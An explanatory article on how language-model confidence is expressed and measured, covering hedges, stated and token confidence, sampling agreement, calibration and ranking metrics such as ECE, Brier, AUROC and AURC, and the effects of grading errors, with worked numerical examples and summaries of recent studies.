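# Relative confidence and absolute hedging in language model answers

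## What it means for a model to be more or less confident

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions this way, and some of their answers are wrong. Researchers therefore study model confidence, which means signs of how likely an answer is to be right, either in the answer itself or in the computation behind it. Confidence has a level, such as 90% or 60%, and an order, which is how the confidence in one claim compares with the confidence in another. A model can rank its claims correctly even when its confidence levels are wrong.

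Suppose someone asks a model about the film *Fight Club*. It might answer, "David Fincher directed it, and it came out in 1999. I think it cost about $63 million." Or it might answer, "I believe David Fincher directed it, and it probably came out in 1999. It might possibly have cost something like $63 million, but I'm really not sure." The claims are the same, but a reader of the first answer will probably take the director and the year as settled, while a reader of the second may feel obliged to look up everything. Both answers express the least confidence in the budget, so a reader with time to check only one fact would check that one. Neither reader learns how often a claim worded like the one about the budget turns out to be true, because "I think" could go with a 95% chance in one model and a 50% chance in another.

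If the bold version drops its "I think", its wording no longer shows which answers it is more confident in. This was normal a few years ago. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked leading models of the time factual questions with an ordinary prompt. The models expressed no doubt, even on questions where the same model gave conflicting answers when asked again.

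### The signals and who can see them

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. Yona and colleagues split answers into claims. For example, an answer about Barack Obama might call him an American politician without hedging, but include "I think" before his year of birth. This answer contains two claims, the second expressed with more doubt than the first.

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, such as "probably" or "I think". Many papers call it an epistemic marker. Anyone who reads the answer can see the hedges, but someone has to decide how much doubt each phrase conveys before it can be compared with numbers. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on its wording. They had another model, Gemini Ultra, assign these scores, which agreed fairly well with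 a survey of how people read the same phrases.

Stated confidence is a number the model writes out to give the probability that its answer is right. An ordinary user can get it by asking. Some researchers request the answer and the number together, others request the number in a separate step, and some offer a list of labels instead of a scale. The numbers tend to be coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values.

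Token confidence is a score that a developer computes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one, so longer answers score lower whatever their quality, and researchers usually correct for length. For two tokens, the correction is to take the square root, which gives 0.6. Cacioli instead averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives about −0.51 for the same answer. Switching between these two scores is an order-preserving change, because one rises whenever the other does and they therefore rank any set of answers identically.

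Only developers can use this signal, and only if the company running the model provides the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Google's models on the company's cloud platform. A year later J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why it had stopped working and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return logprobs. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting probabilities from several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning switched off, while other versions returned an error. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software library lists logprobs requests as ignored.

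Sampling agreement needs no such access. It involves asking a model the same question many times and measuring the share of answers that agree with the one being scored. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) also uses the example of *Fight Club*. If a model names David Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 separate trials, its inferred confidence in that answer is about 95%. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its inferred confidence in Fincher is about 40%. A patient user could do this by hand, but in practice developers and researchers do it, since every extra answer costs money.

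The resulting percentage depends partly on a setting called temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more or less random. Suppose a model has only two possible one-token answers and gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. Under the formula that Keeling and Street set out, the more likely answer gets 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% at a temperature of 2, though the model itself is the same. They suggest a temperature of 1, without excluding unlikely tokens, as the neutral choice because it matches the conditions of training.

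Unlike a user or the developer of a new application, an overseer (someone responsible for a model's answers in bulk) has a log of many answers, some of which people have since checked. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are correct, can only be measured over a set of answers, because a single answer can't show whether "80%" was the right number. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. A user who suspects that a model's stated confidence is too high therefore has no published figure to correct it by.

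### Level without order, and order without level

Cacioli contrasts two imaginary models. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B gives 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones, and it is right 80% of the time. B's average confidence is 88%, eight points above its accuracy. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. By this measure, A is nearly perfect and B is clearly worse.

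Suppose each model answers a hundred questions and its user has time to check twenty answers. A's ten errors look the same as its ninety correct answers, so its user checks at random, finds two errors on average and misses eight. B makes twenty errors, but its confidence, unlike A's, discriminates between right and wrong answers. Its errors are the twenty answers it gives at 60%, so its user checks those and finds every error.

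The example is idealised, since no real model separates its errors so cleanly. Every answer B gives at 60% confidence is wrong, so a user who took that number at face value and acted on those answers would be wrong every time. B's ranking shows which answers to check first, but the ranking alone doesn't show when to stop checking.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a measure of ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, because it leaves open what the confidence scores mean. They have a point when someone must judge a single answer against a fixed threshold, such as acting on a diagnosis only if it is at least 90% likely. But they also credit calibration with making a model's errors distinguishable from its correct answers, and that benefit comes from ranking. In their own example, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated,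 but nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong.

### What "more confident than" can compare

The phrase "relative confidence" covers several comparisons, and evidence about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Most research compares a model's confidence in its answers to different questions, such as whether it is surer of its answer about the film than of its answer about the French Revolution. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) note that the confidence scores models state are too coarse for this comparison. GPT-4 had given the same score of 0.9 on half of the examples in twelve datasets, so those answers could not be ranked against each other. The researchers instead showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident of having answered correctly. They repeated this over many random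 pairs and turned the results into scores, as one ranks chess players from their games.

One of their scoring methods, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question a positive score *s* and sets the chance that question *i* beats question *j* at *s<sub>i</sub>*/(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). Scores of 3 and 1 give a 75% chance, and so do scores of 30 and 10. The language model's preferences therefore show only its confidence in each question relative to the others. A model that is right on nearly all of the questions could have the same preferences as one that is right on hardly any.

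A reader with a single answer needs to compare the model's confidence in the claims within it, such as the director and the budget in the *Fight Club* answer. A model that ranks whole questions well might still write every sentence of a long answer in the same assured tone, and then its ranking doesn't help this reader.

Hedging words can also be compared with each other, for example by testing whether a model's confidence is higher when it uses "probably" than when it uses "perhaps". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, gave each hedge a value by averaging the sampling agreement of the sentences in which a model used it. They point out that a model might use "perhaps" quite differently from people, even for claims on which its confidence is high, and still use it consistently. A reader who had learned the model's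 habits could then decode the word, but one who took it as ordinary English would misjudge the model's confidence and might also rank its hedges in the wrong order.

### Tracking the truth and reporting an internal state

So far the test of confidence has been whether the answer is right. Yona and colleagues instead call an answer faithful when the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's own confidence in it. They measure that confidence by sampling twenty more answers and checking how well they agree with the claim. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. For example, if a model states one claim with a decisiveness of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.95, and hedges another to a decisiveness of 0.5 with a confidence of 0.4, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10 and the score is 0.925.

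That calculation does not depend on whether the answer is true. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all twenty samples and state it without hedging, and the answer is then perfectly faithful but false. Conversely, a model could learn from imitating a well-calibrated person to write "70%" on the kinds of question it gets right 70% of the time, without the number reflecting any assessment of its own. For this reason, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, treats the two standards separately.

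Researchers disagree about whether models have an internal state of confidence to report. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but they doubt that the usual techniques detect them. Token probabilities, for example, apply to strings of words, whereas a belief is about what the words mean. Newer work has made part of the question testable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models sixteen differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the responses predicted the rest well, and the models' stated probabilities measured that number fairly well. Weaker models were less predictable. Some of their responses still seemed to depend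 on one shared quantity, but its numerical scale changed with the wording of the request.

Experiments on a model's internal activity also suggest that its stated confidence draws on an assessment it forms while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity researchers can read and alter. They copied the activity at the line break just after the answer from a question on which the model's confidence was low into one on which it was high. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. Token probabilities also left much of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

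It is less clear what that assessment is about. A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then either stand by the answer or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token confidence showed no such consistent difference.

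If a model simply withdraws every answer below some confidence cut-off, its confidence will predict the withdrawals very well, even if it has little to do with whether the answers are right. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence the part that token confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by an answer, but it was close to useless for telling whether the answer was right.

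This fits with Smolin and Wilder's result, since a confidence score can predict a model's behavior very well and still be a mediocre guide to the facts. Better reporting of confidence may not close that gap. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated and token confidence each capture only part of a richer internal representation, but even that representation could be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

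A model's confidence numbers and hedges may make all its claims sound too certain or too uncertain. A user reading one answer, a developer reading a thousand and an overseer reading a log all need to know when they can still safely assume that the claims the model marks as weaker are more likely to be wrong.

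## How calibration and ranking are measured

To measure calibration or discrimination, a researcher needs a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. Among the common measures, ECE and the Brier score depend on the values of the confidence scores, while AUROC and AURC depend only on their order.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Sorted from highest confidence to lowest, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong, so its accuracy is 0.60. With one prompt, the model gives bold confidence scores, which fall from 0.99 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and average 0.945. With another prompt, it gives hedged scores, which fall from 0.55 to 0.10 in steps of 0.05 and average 0.325. Compared with the accuracy, the bold scores are far too high on average and the hedged scores far too low. Both sets put the answers in the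 same order, because each hedged score is five times the corresponding bold score minus 4.4, and this conversion preserves order.

### Measures that depend on the numbers

To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |acc<sub>b</sub> − conf<sub>b</sub>|

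Here *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number in bin *b*, and acc<sub>b</sub> and conf<sub>b</sub> are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

With ten bins of equal width, all the bold scores fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Its average confidence is 0.945 and its accuracy is 0.60, so ECE is 0.345. The hedged scores spread over five bins with two answers each. In the highest bin, the average confidence is 0.525 and both answers are right, so the gap is 0.475. The other four gaps are 0.075, 0.675, 0.275 and 0.125, and ECE is the average of all five, 0.325.

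ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all the hedged scores share one bin, ECE drops to 0.275, because scores that are too high partly cancel out scores that are too low. With twenty bins, every hedged answer is alone in its bin, where accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and ECE rises to 0.455. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

If the model instead gave all ten answers a score of 0.60, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about constant scores in general.

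The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence score *c<sub>i</sub>* and the verdict *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²

Confident mistakes dominate the total. The fourth answer is wrong, so its bold score of 0.96 adds 0.92 to the sum, while a right answer with the same score would add less than 0.002. A lower Brier score is better. The bold scores get 0.344 and the hedged ones get 0.256, but the constant 0.60 is better than both, at 0.240.

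The ranking is still useful. With hindsight, one could keep it and assign better confidence values: 1 for the first three answers, 2/3 for the next three, 1/2 for the next two and 0 for the last two. This would give a Brier score of 0.117, about half that of the constant.

A decomposition from weather forecasting separates the two influences:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × (conf<sub>b</sub> − acc<sub>b</sub>)². This is the error in the level, so despite the name, a low value is good.
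- Resolution = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × (acc<sub>b</sub> − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly wrong ones.
- Uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc). It depends only on how often the model is right.

Splitting the ten answers into five bins of two, from the top of the ranking down, gives bin accuracies of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of scores then have a resolution of 0.14 and an uncertainty of 0.24, but the reliability error is 0.244 for the bold scores and 0.156 for the hedged ones. The difference in level therefore explains the whole difference between their Brier scores. The constant has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.24.

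Binning can also distort this calculation. With ten bins of equal width, the bold scores all fall in one bin, so their resolution is zero even though they rank the answers exactly as the hedged scores do. The three terms then add up to 0.359 instead of the true 0.344. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the formula is exact only when scores within a bin hardly vary, and for stated confidence it was off by 0.003 to 0.006.

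ECE and resolution can favor different signals in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals on 842 questions, of which small Qwen models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence, converted from verbal labels into calibrated numbers, had a better ECE than sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score. The calibrated numbers stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like the constant in the example. A developer choosing by ECE alone would have picked the signal that was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

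### Measures that depend only on the order

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. If *s*<sup>+</sup> is the score of a randomly chosen right answer and *s*<sup>−</sup> that of a randomly chosen wrong answer, then

AUROC = P(*s*<sup>+</sup> > *s*<sup>−</sup>) + ½ P(*s*<sup>+</sup> = *s*<sup>−</sup>)

The six right and four wrong answers in the example form 24 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place ranks above three right answers, and the one in seventh place ranks above one. The other 20 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.833. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

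The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold falls. The area under the curve equals the probability in the formula.

AURC is about selective prediction, in which a system accepts only the answers above a threshold. As the threshold falls, coverage grows and selective risk usually grows with it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes AURC as the plain average of the selective risks at evenly spaced levels of coverage:

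AURC = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>k</sub> (errors among the top *k* answers) / *k*, for *k* from 1 to *n*

In the example, accepting one, two or three answers produces no errors. Accepting four produces one error, a risk of 1/4. Accepting five to ten answers gives risks of 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, and the average of all ten risks is 0.189. With the constant score, no threshold separates the answers, so the only possible risk is 0.40.

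The area under the risk-coverage curve also equals a sum of weights, one for each error, as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. Each weight depends only on where the error falls when the answers are ranked from most to least confident. With *n* answers, an error in place *k* adds (1/*n*) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*n*). Among ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010.

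Neither formula contains the size of a score. AUROC depends on which of two scores is higher, and AURC on each answer's place in the ranking, and an order-preserving change affects neither. The two sets of scores therefore get identical results on both measures, as this table shows (ECE uses ten bins of equal width):

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.344 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
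| Hedged, 0.55 to 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Constant, 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 0.400 |

This invariance is useful for comparing rankings, but it hides the effect of a fixed threshold. A program that accepts every answer scoring at least 0.90 would accept all ten bold answers and none of the hedged ones.

### How the mix of questions affects AUROC

A model's AUROC depends on which questions it is tested on. Suppose someone adds ten very easy questions to the example, and the model answers them all correctly with higher confidence than any of the original ten. The answers now form 64 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which 60 are in the correct order. AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.94, even though the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on the original questions.

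Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a more extreme case. A model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, and every answer gets a score of 1. It answers a hard question ten times and is right once, and every answer gets a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 for each question separately, because the score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one but not right from wrong answers to the same question.

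They then looked for the same pattern in five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They scored each response by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were, averaged over the response. For every model and every version of the score, the scores separated easier questions from harder ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers.

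Stated confidence can reflect more than a guess at a question's difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a test that compared right and wrong attempts only when their questions had the same difficulty score. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models.

How much this matters depends on what the confidence scores are used for. Someone choosing which of many factual answers to look up benefits from knowing which questions are hard for the model. That knowledge doesn't help a program pick the best of several answers to one question, because the difficulty is the same for all of them, so a high AUROC from a mixed set of questions could be badly misleading.

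### How accuracy affects AURC

AURC depends on both how well a model ranks its answers and how many it gets right. If the model in the example had ranked its four errors below all its correct answers, its AURC would be 0.113. A model that is right 90% of the time and ranks its answers at random has an expected AURC of 0.10. The second model's lower AURC counts as better, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

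A common remedy is to subtract the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy from its actual AURC. The difference, called "excess AURC", is 0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076 in the example. This subtraction does not completely remove the influence of accuracy, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024).

They also object to the weight that AURC gives to confident errors. If the errors in the example were in places three, eight, nine and ten instead of four, seven, nine and ten, AUROC would still be 20/24, but AURC would rise from 0.189 to 0.208 because one error moved closer to the top. In a test with photographs, a system scored better on AURC than a rival that was more accurate and ranked its answers better. The cause was a few confident errors, many of them on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

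Traub and colleagues propose counting accepted errors as a share of all answers instead of as a share of the accepted ones. Averaged over coverage, this gives a measure they call AUGRC, which has a simple relation to AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

For the ten answers, the result is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second would remain even if the ranking were perfect. Using AUGRC instead of AURC to compare thirteen ways of scoring confidence in image classifiers changed the top three on five of six datasets.

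A heavy weight on confident errors can be appropriate. If a company plans to accept only the most confident tenth of a model's answers, only errors in that tenth will reach its customers. The company would learn more from the selective risk at 10% coverage than from either average.

### Ties and missing thresholds

The ten answers all have different scores, but models often repeat the same few numbers. Rounding the bold scores to the nearest 0.05 leaves two answers at 1.00, five at 0.95 and three at 0.90. AUROC falls from 0.833 to 0.75 because some pairs that were in the correct order are now ties. A user who sets a cutoff on the rounded scores can accept two, seven or all ten answers, but can't pick the best five.

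With many ties, an AUROC above chance can come from very few answers. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to nine answers, three of them wrong, and 0.90 to a tenth, which is also wrong. The AUROC is 0.625, even though only one answer has a different score. Small open models behaved much like this in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Their stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, which came from the 3–13% of responses below the usual maximum.

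Ties cause a larger problem for areas under curves, because the area depends on how the curve is drawn between the available thresholds. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) studies this problem using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. A larger area is better, and by convention accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything. Between two thresholds, one can hold accuracy constant until the next threshold (stepwise interpolation) or draw a straight line between the two points (linear interpolation).

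The choice makes a large difference even in the example:

| Scores for the ten answers | Stepwise area | Linear area |
|---|---|---|
| Ten distinct values | 0.811 | 0.831 |
| Rounded to three values | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Constant | 0.600 | 0.800 |

Linear interpolation hides nearly all of the damage from rounding. It also gives the constant score an area of 0.80, because the line rises from an accuracy of 0.60 when the system accepts everything to 1 when it accepts nothing. No one could achieve the accuracies in between, because accepting a random half of the tied answers would still give an expected accuracy of 0.60.

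Merdjanovska and colleagues found this kind of sparsity in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. When it labelled 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative, it used only eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the remaining labels. Reaching at least 98% meant moving to the next threshold and rejecting 39.7%.

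They then compared five ways of scoring the model's confidence, averaging over four classification datasets. Sampling agreement ranked first under linear interpolation, with an area of 0.808, but last under stepwise interpolation, with 0.683. Agreement could take very few values because they had drawn only four samples per question. Token confidence had hardly any ties and scored 0.723 under both methods of interpolation, but it moved from last place to third as the others fell. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sampling agreement also dropped from first to last, among four methods.

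Much published research may contain this error. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code of several earlier papers and found that researchers commonly used a general area-under-the-curve function, which connects points with straight lines. The same software library has functions that interpolate correctly for AUROC and some other measures, but none for the accuracy-rejection curve. A ranking of methods based on that curve is therefore hard to trust unless the paper states how it handled ties.

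### Separating confidence from skill

Psychologists studied the same two properties in people long before language models existed. They use "metacognitive sensitivity" for discrimination and "metacognitive bias" for a tendency to report too much or too little confidence.

Sensitivity depends partly on how well someone can do the task. A person who clearly sees the difference between two images has good evidence both for making the choice and for judging whether it was right. On a harder task, the evidence for both gets worse. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the person uses the evidence poorly, or only that there was little evidence to use.

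Psychologists separate the two explanations with a measure called meta-d′. It applies to tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The ability to do the task is d′:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate could be the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the distances are about 1 and −1, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

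Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all of the available evidence. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.75, so the ratings reflect only part of that evidence.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found M-ratios of about 0.65 to 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, using at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models had to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. AUROC followed d′ closely, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the sentiment task.

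AUROC still matters to a user deciding which answers to check, because a ranking that poorly separates right answers from wrong ones is a poor guide, whatever the reason. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model's confidence reports could improve without the model getting better at the task.

### Why meta-d′ fails for open questions

A question like "Who directed *Fight Club*?" allows many possible responses rather than two, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate, and therefore no d′ in the usual sense. Some researchers get around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. Cacioli objects that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of verdicts and confidence scores, which forces their ratio to be close to 1. When Cacioli tried this approach, the small differences that remained between models mostly reflected whether confidence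 varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. Other researchers change the task, for example by converting multiple-choice questions into questions with two options, a method Liu and colleagues describe in their survey.

Cacioli instead uses normalised mutual information, which works for any kind of question:

normalised information = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H*(correct) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a randomly chosen answer is right. It is largest when accuracy is 50%. *I*(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence score reduces that uncertainty. The ratio of *I* to *H* is 0 if the score gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty.

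For the ten answers, *H*(correct) is 0.971 bits. Four of the five most confident answers are right, and two of the other five are. Knowing which half an answer is in reduces the uncertainty by an average of 0.125 bits, to 0.846, so the normalised information is 0.125/0.971, or about 13%.

Small samples inflate this figure. With five groups of two answers, it rises to 59%, and with each answer in its own group, it reaches 100%, because every group then contains only right or only wrong answers. Cacioli used eight groups with thousands of answers and corrected for the remaining inflation by shuffling the verdicts 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appeared by chance.

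The measure also doesn't show whether higher scores tend to go to correct or incorrect answers. If the order of the model's scores in the example were reversed, AUROC would fall from 20/24 to 4/24, but the normalised information would stay the same. The measure is therefore best read alongside AUROC. On Cacioli's data, the two measures ranked the models identically.

### When the grading is wrong

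All these measures rely on the verdicts being correct, and a single wrong verdict can change the results a great deal. If the fourth answer in the example was right but the grader rejected it because of its wording, correcting the verdict raises AUROC from 0.833 to 0.952 and lowers AURC from 0.189 to 0.079.

Automatic graders often mark correct answers wrong, which makes a model that was confident in those answers look overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a grader that compared each answer with a reference text and rejected "Hazell" because the reference was "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four percentage points and that of a Claude Sonnet model by three, and made both look better calibrated.

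If the grader and the confidence score share a bias, collecting more data will not remove the resulting measurement error. For example, if the grader tends to reject long answers, token confidence that is not corrected for length will seem to predict errors that are really grading mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a shared bias systematically shifts AUROC and can make one confidence method look better than another.

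A grading problem overturned one of Cacioli's results. The experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3, one Mistral model and one Gemma model. Each answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The score was token confidence, corrected for length.

An earlier version of the paper reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. On TriviaQA, ranking the models by accuracy and ranking them by how informative their confidence was gave exactly opposite orders, a correlation of −1.00. Mistral had the lowest accuracy and the most informative confidence.

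The original grader accepted an answer only if it exactly matched or closely resembled a listed answer, so it often rejected full sentences that contained the right name. Cacioli compared its grades with 1,200 human judgments and found that it had wrongly rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In the corrected version, from July 2026, the grader also accepts any answer that contains a listed name. Its agreement with the human judgments rose from 76% to 86%.

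Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, and its normalised information fell from 0.328 to 0.206, which moved it from first place to third. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. Cacioli withdrew the claim, which had always rested on little evidence. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 24.

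Other findings held up. On TriviaQA, normalised information still ranged from 0.151 for Gemma to 0.300 for the base version of Llama, and all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy but, in three of the four models, hardly changed how informative confidence was. The models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy when Cacioli kept only the more confident half of their answers.

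The ranking of the models is less certain. Cacioli describes Gemma's confidence as the least informative on both sets of questions, but in the paper's own figures for Natural Questions, Mistral scores lower, at 0.085 against Gemma's 0.108. The corrected grader also still rejects some right answers. In a further check by hand, these made up 18.4% of its rejections, and the share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others.

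## How well models rank their right answers above their wrong ones

Stated confidence, token confidence and sampling agreement can each rank a model's right answers above its wrong ones, but how well they do so varies widely. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the AUROC of stated confidence ranges from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.96. No signal is best in every case. The results depend on the kind of model, the format of the questions and, for sampling agreement, the number of extra answers sampled.

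### Stated confidence or token confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, its token confidence is the probability it gave that letter. In this format, token confidence tends to rank answers better than stated confidence. Kumaran compared the two in Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all without step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, and from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 65%. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token confidence, 0.51 to 0.68 for a stated number, and 0.53 to 0.65 when the model chose one of ten verbal labels.

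Kumaran also used all these signals together to predict whether an answer was right. Token confidence alone accounted for 42–87% of what the combination could explain, while stated confidence typically contributed about 2% that no other signal could. Gemma 4 stated 100 for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers, so its stated confidence gave almost no basis for ranking them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also found that stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token confidence on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with a set of models that included a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

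According to *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026), however, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence often did better than token probabilities on factual questions, for models trained with human feedback. The answer format may explain part of the disagreement with newer results. A model that is sure of a free-text answer can still divide its probability between "UK" and "United Kingdom", so the probability of either wording understates its confidence. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has only one letter.

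Translation is an extreme case, because almost every sentence has several good versions. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, on translations from English into five languages, using 534 translations for each language and model. Human annotators had marked the errors in the translations. The study compared how well token probabilities and the models' own ratings of single words identified these errors. Its main measure was F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Token probability scored 0.12 for both models, and numerical ratings of words scored 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. No method did well, although these scores were above the roughly 0.05 for random guessing.

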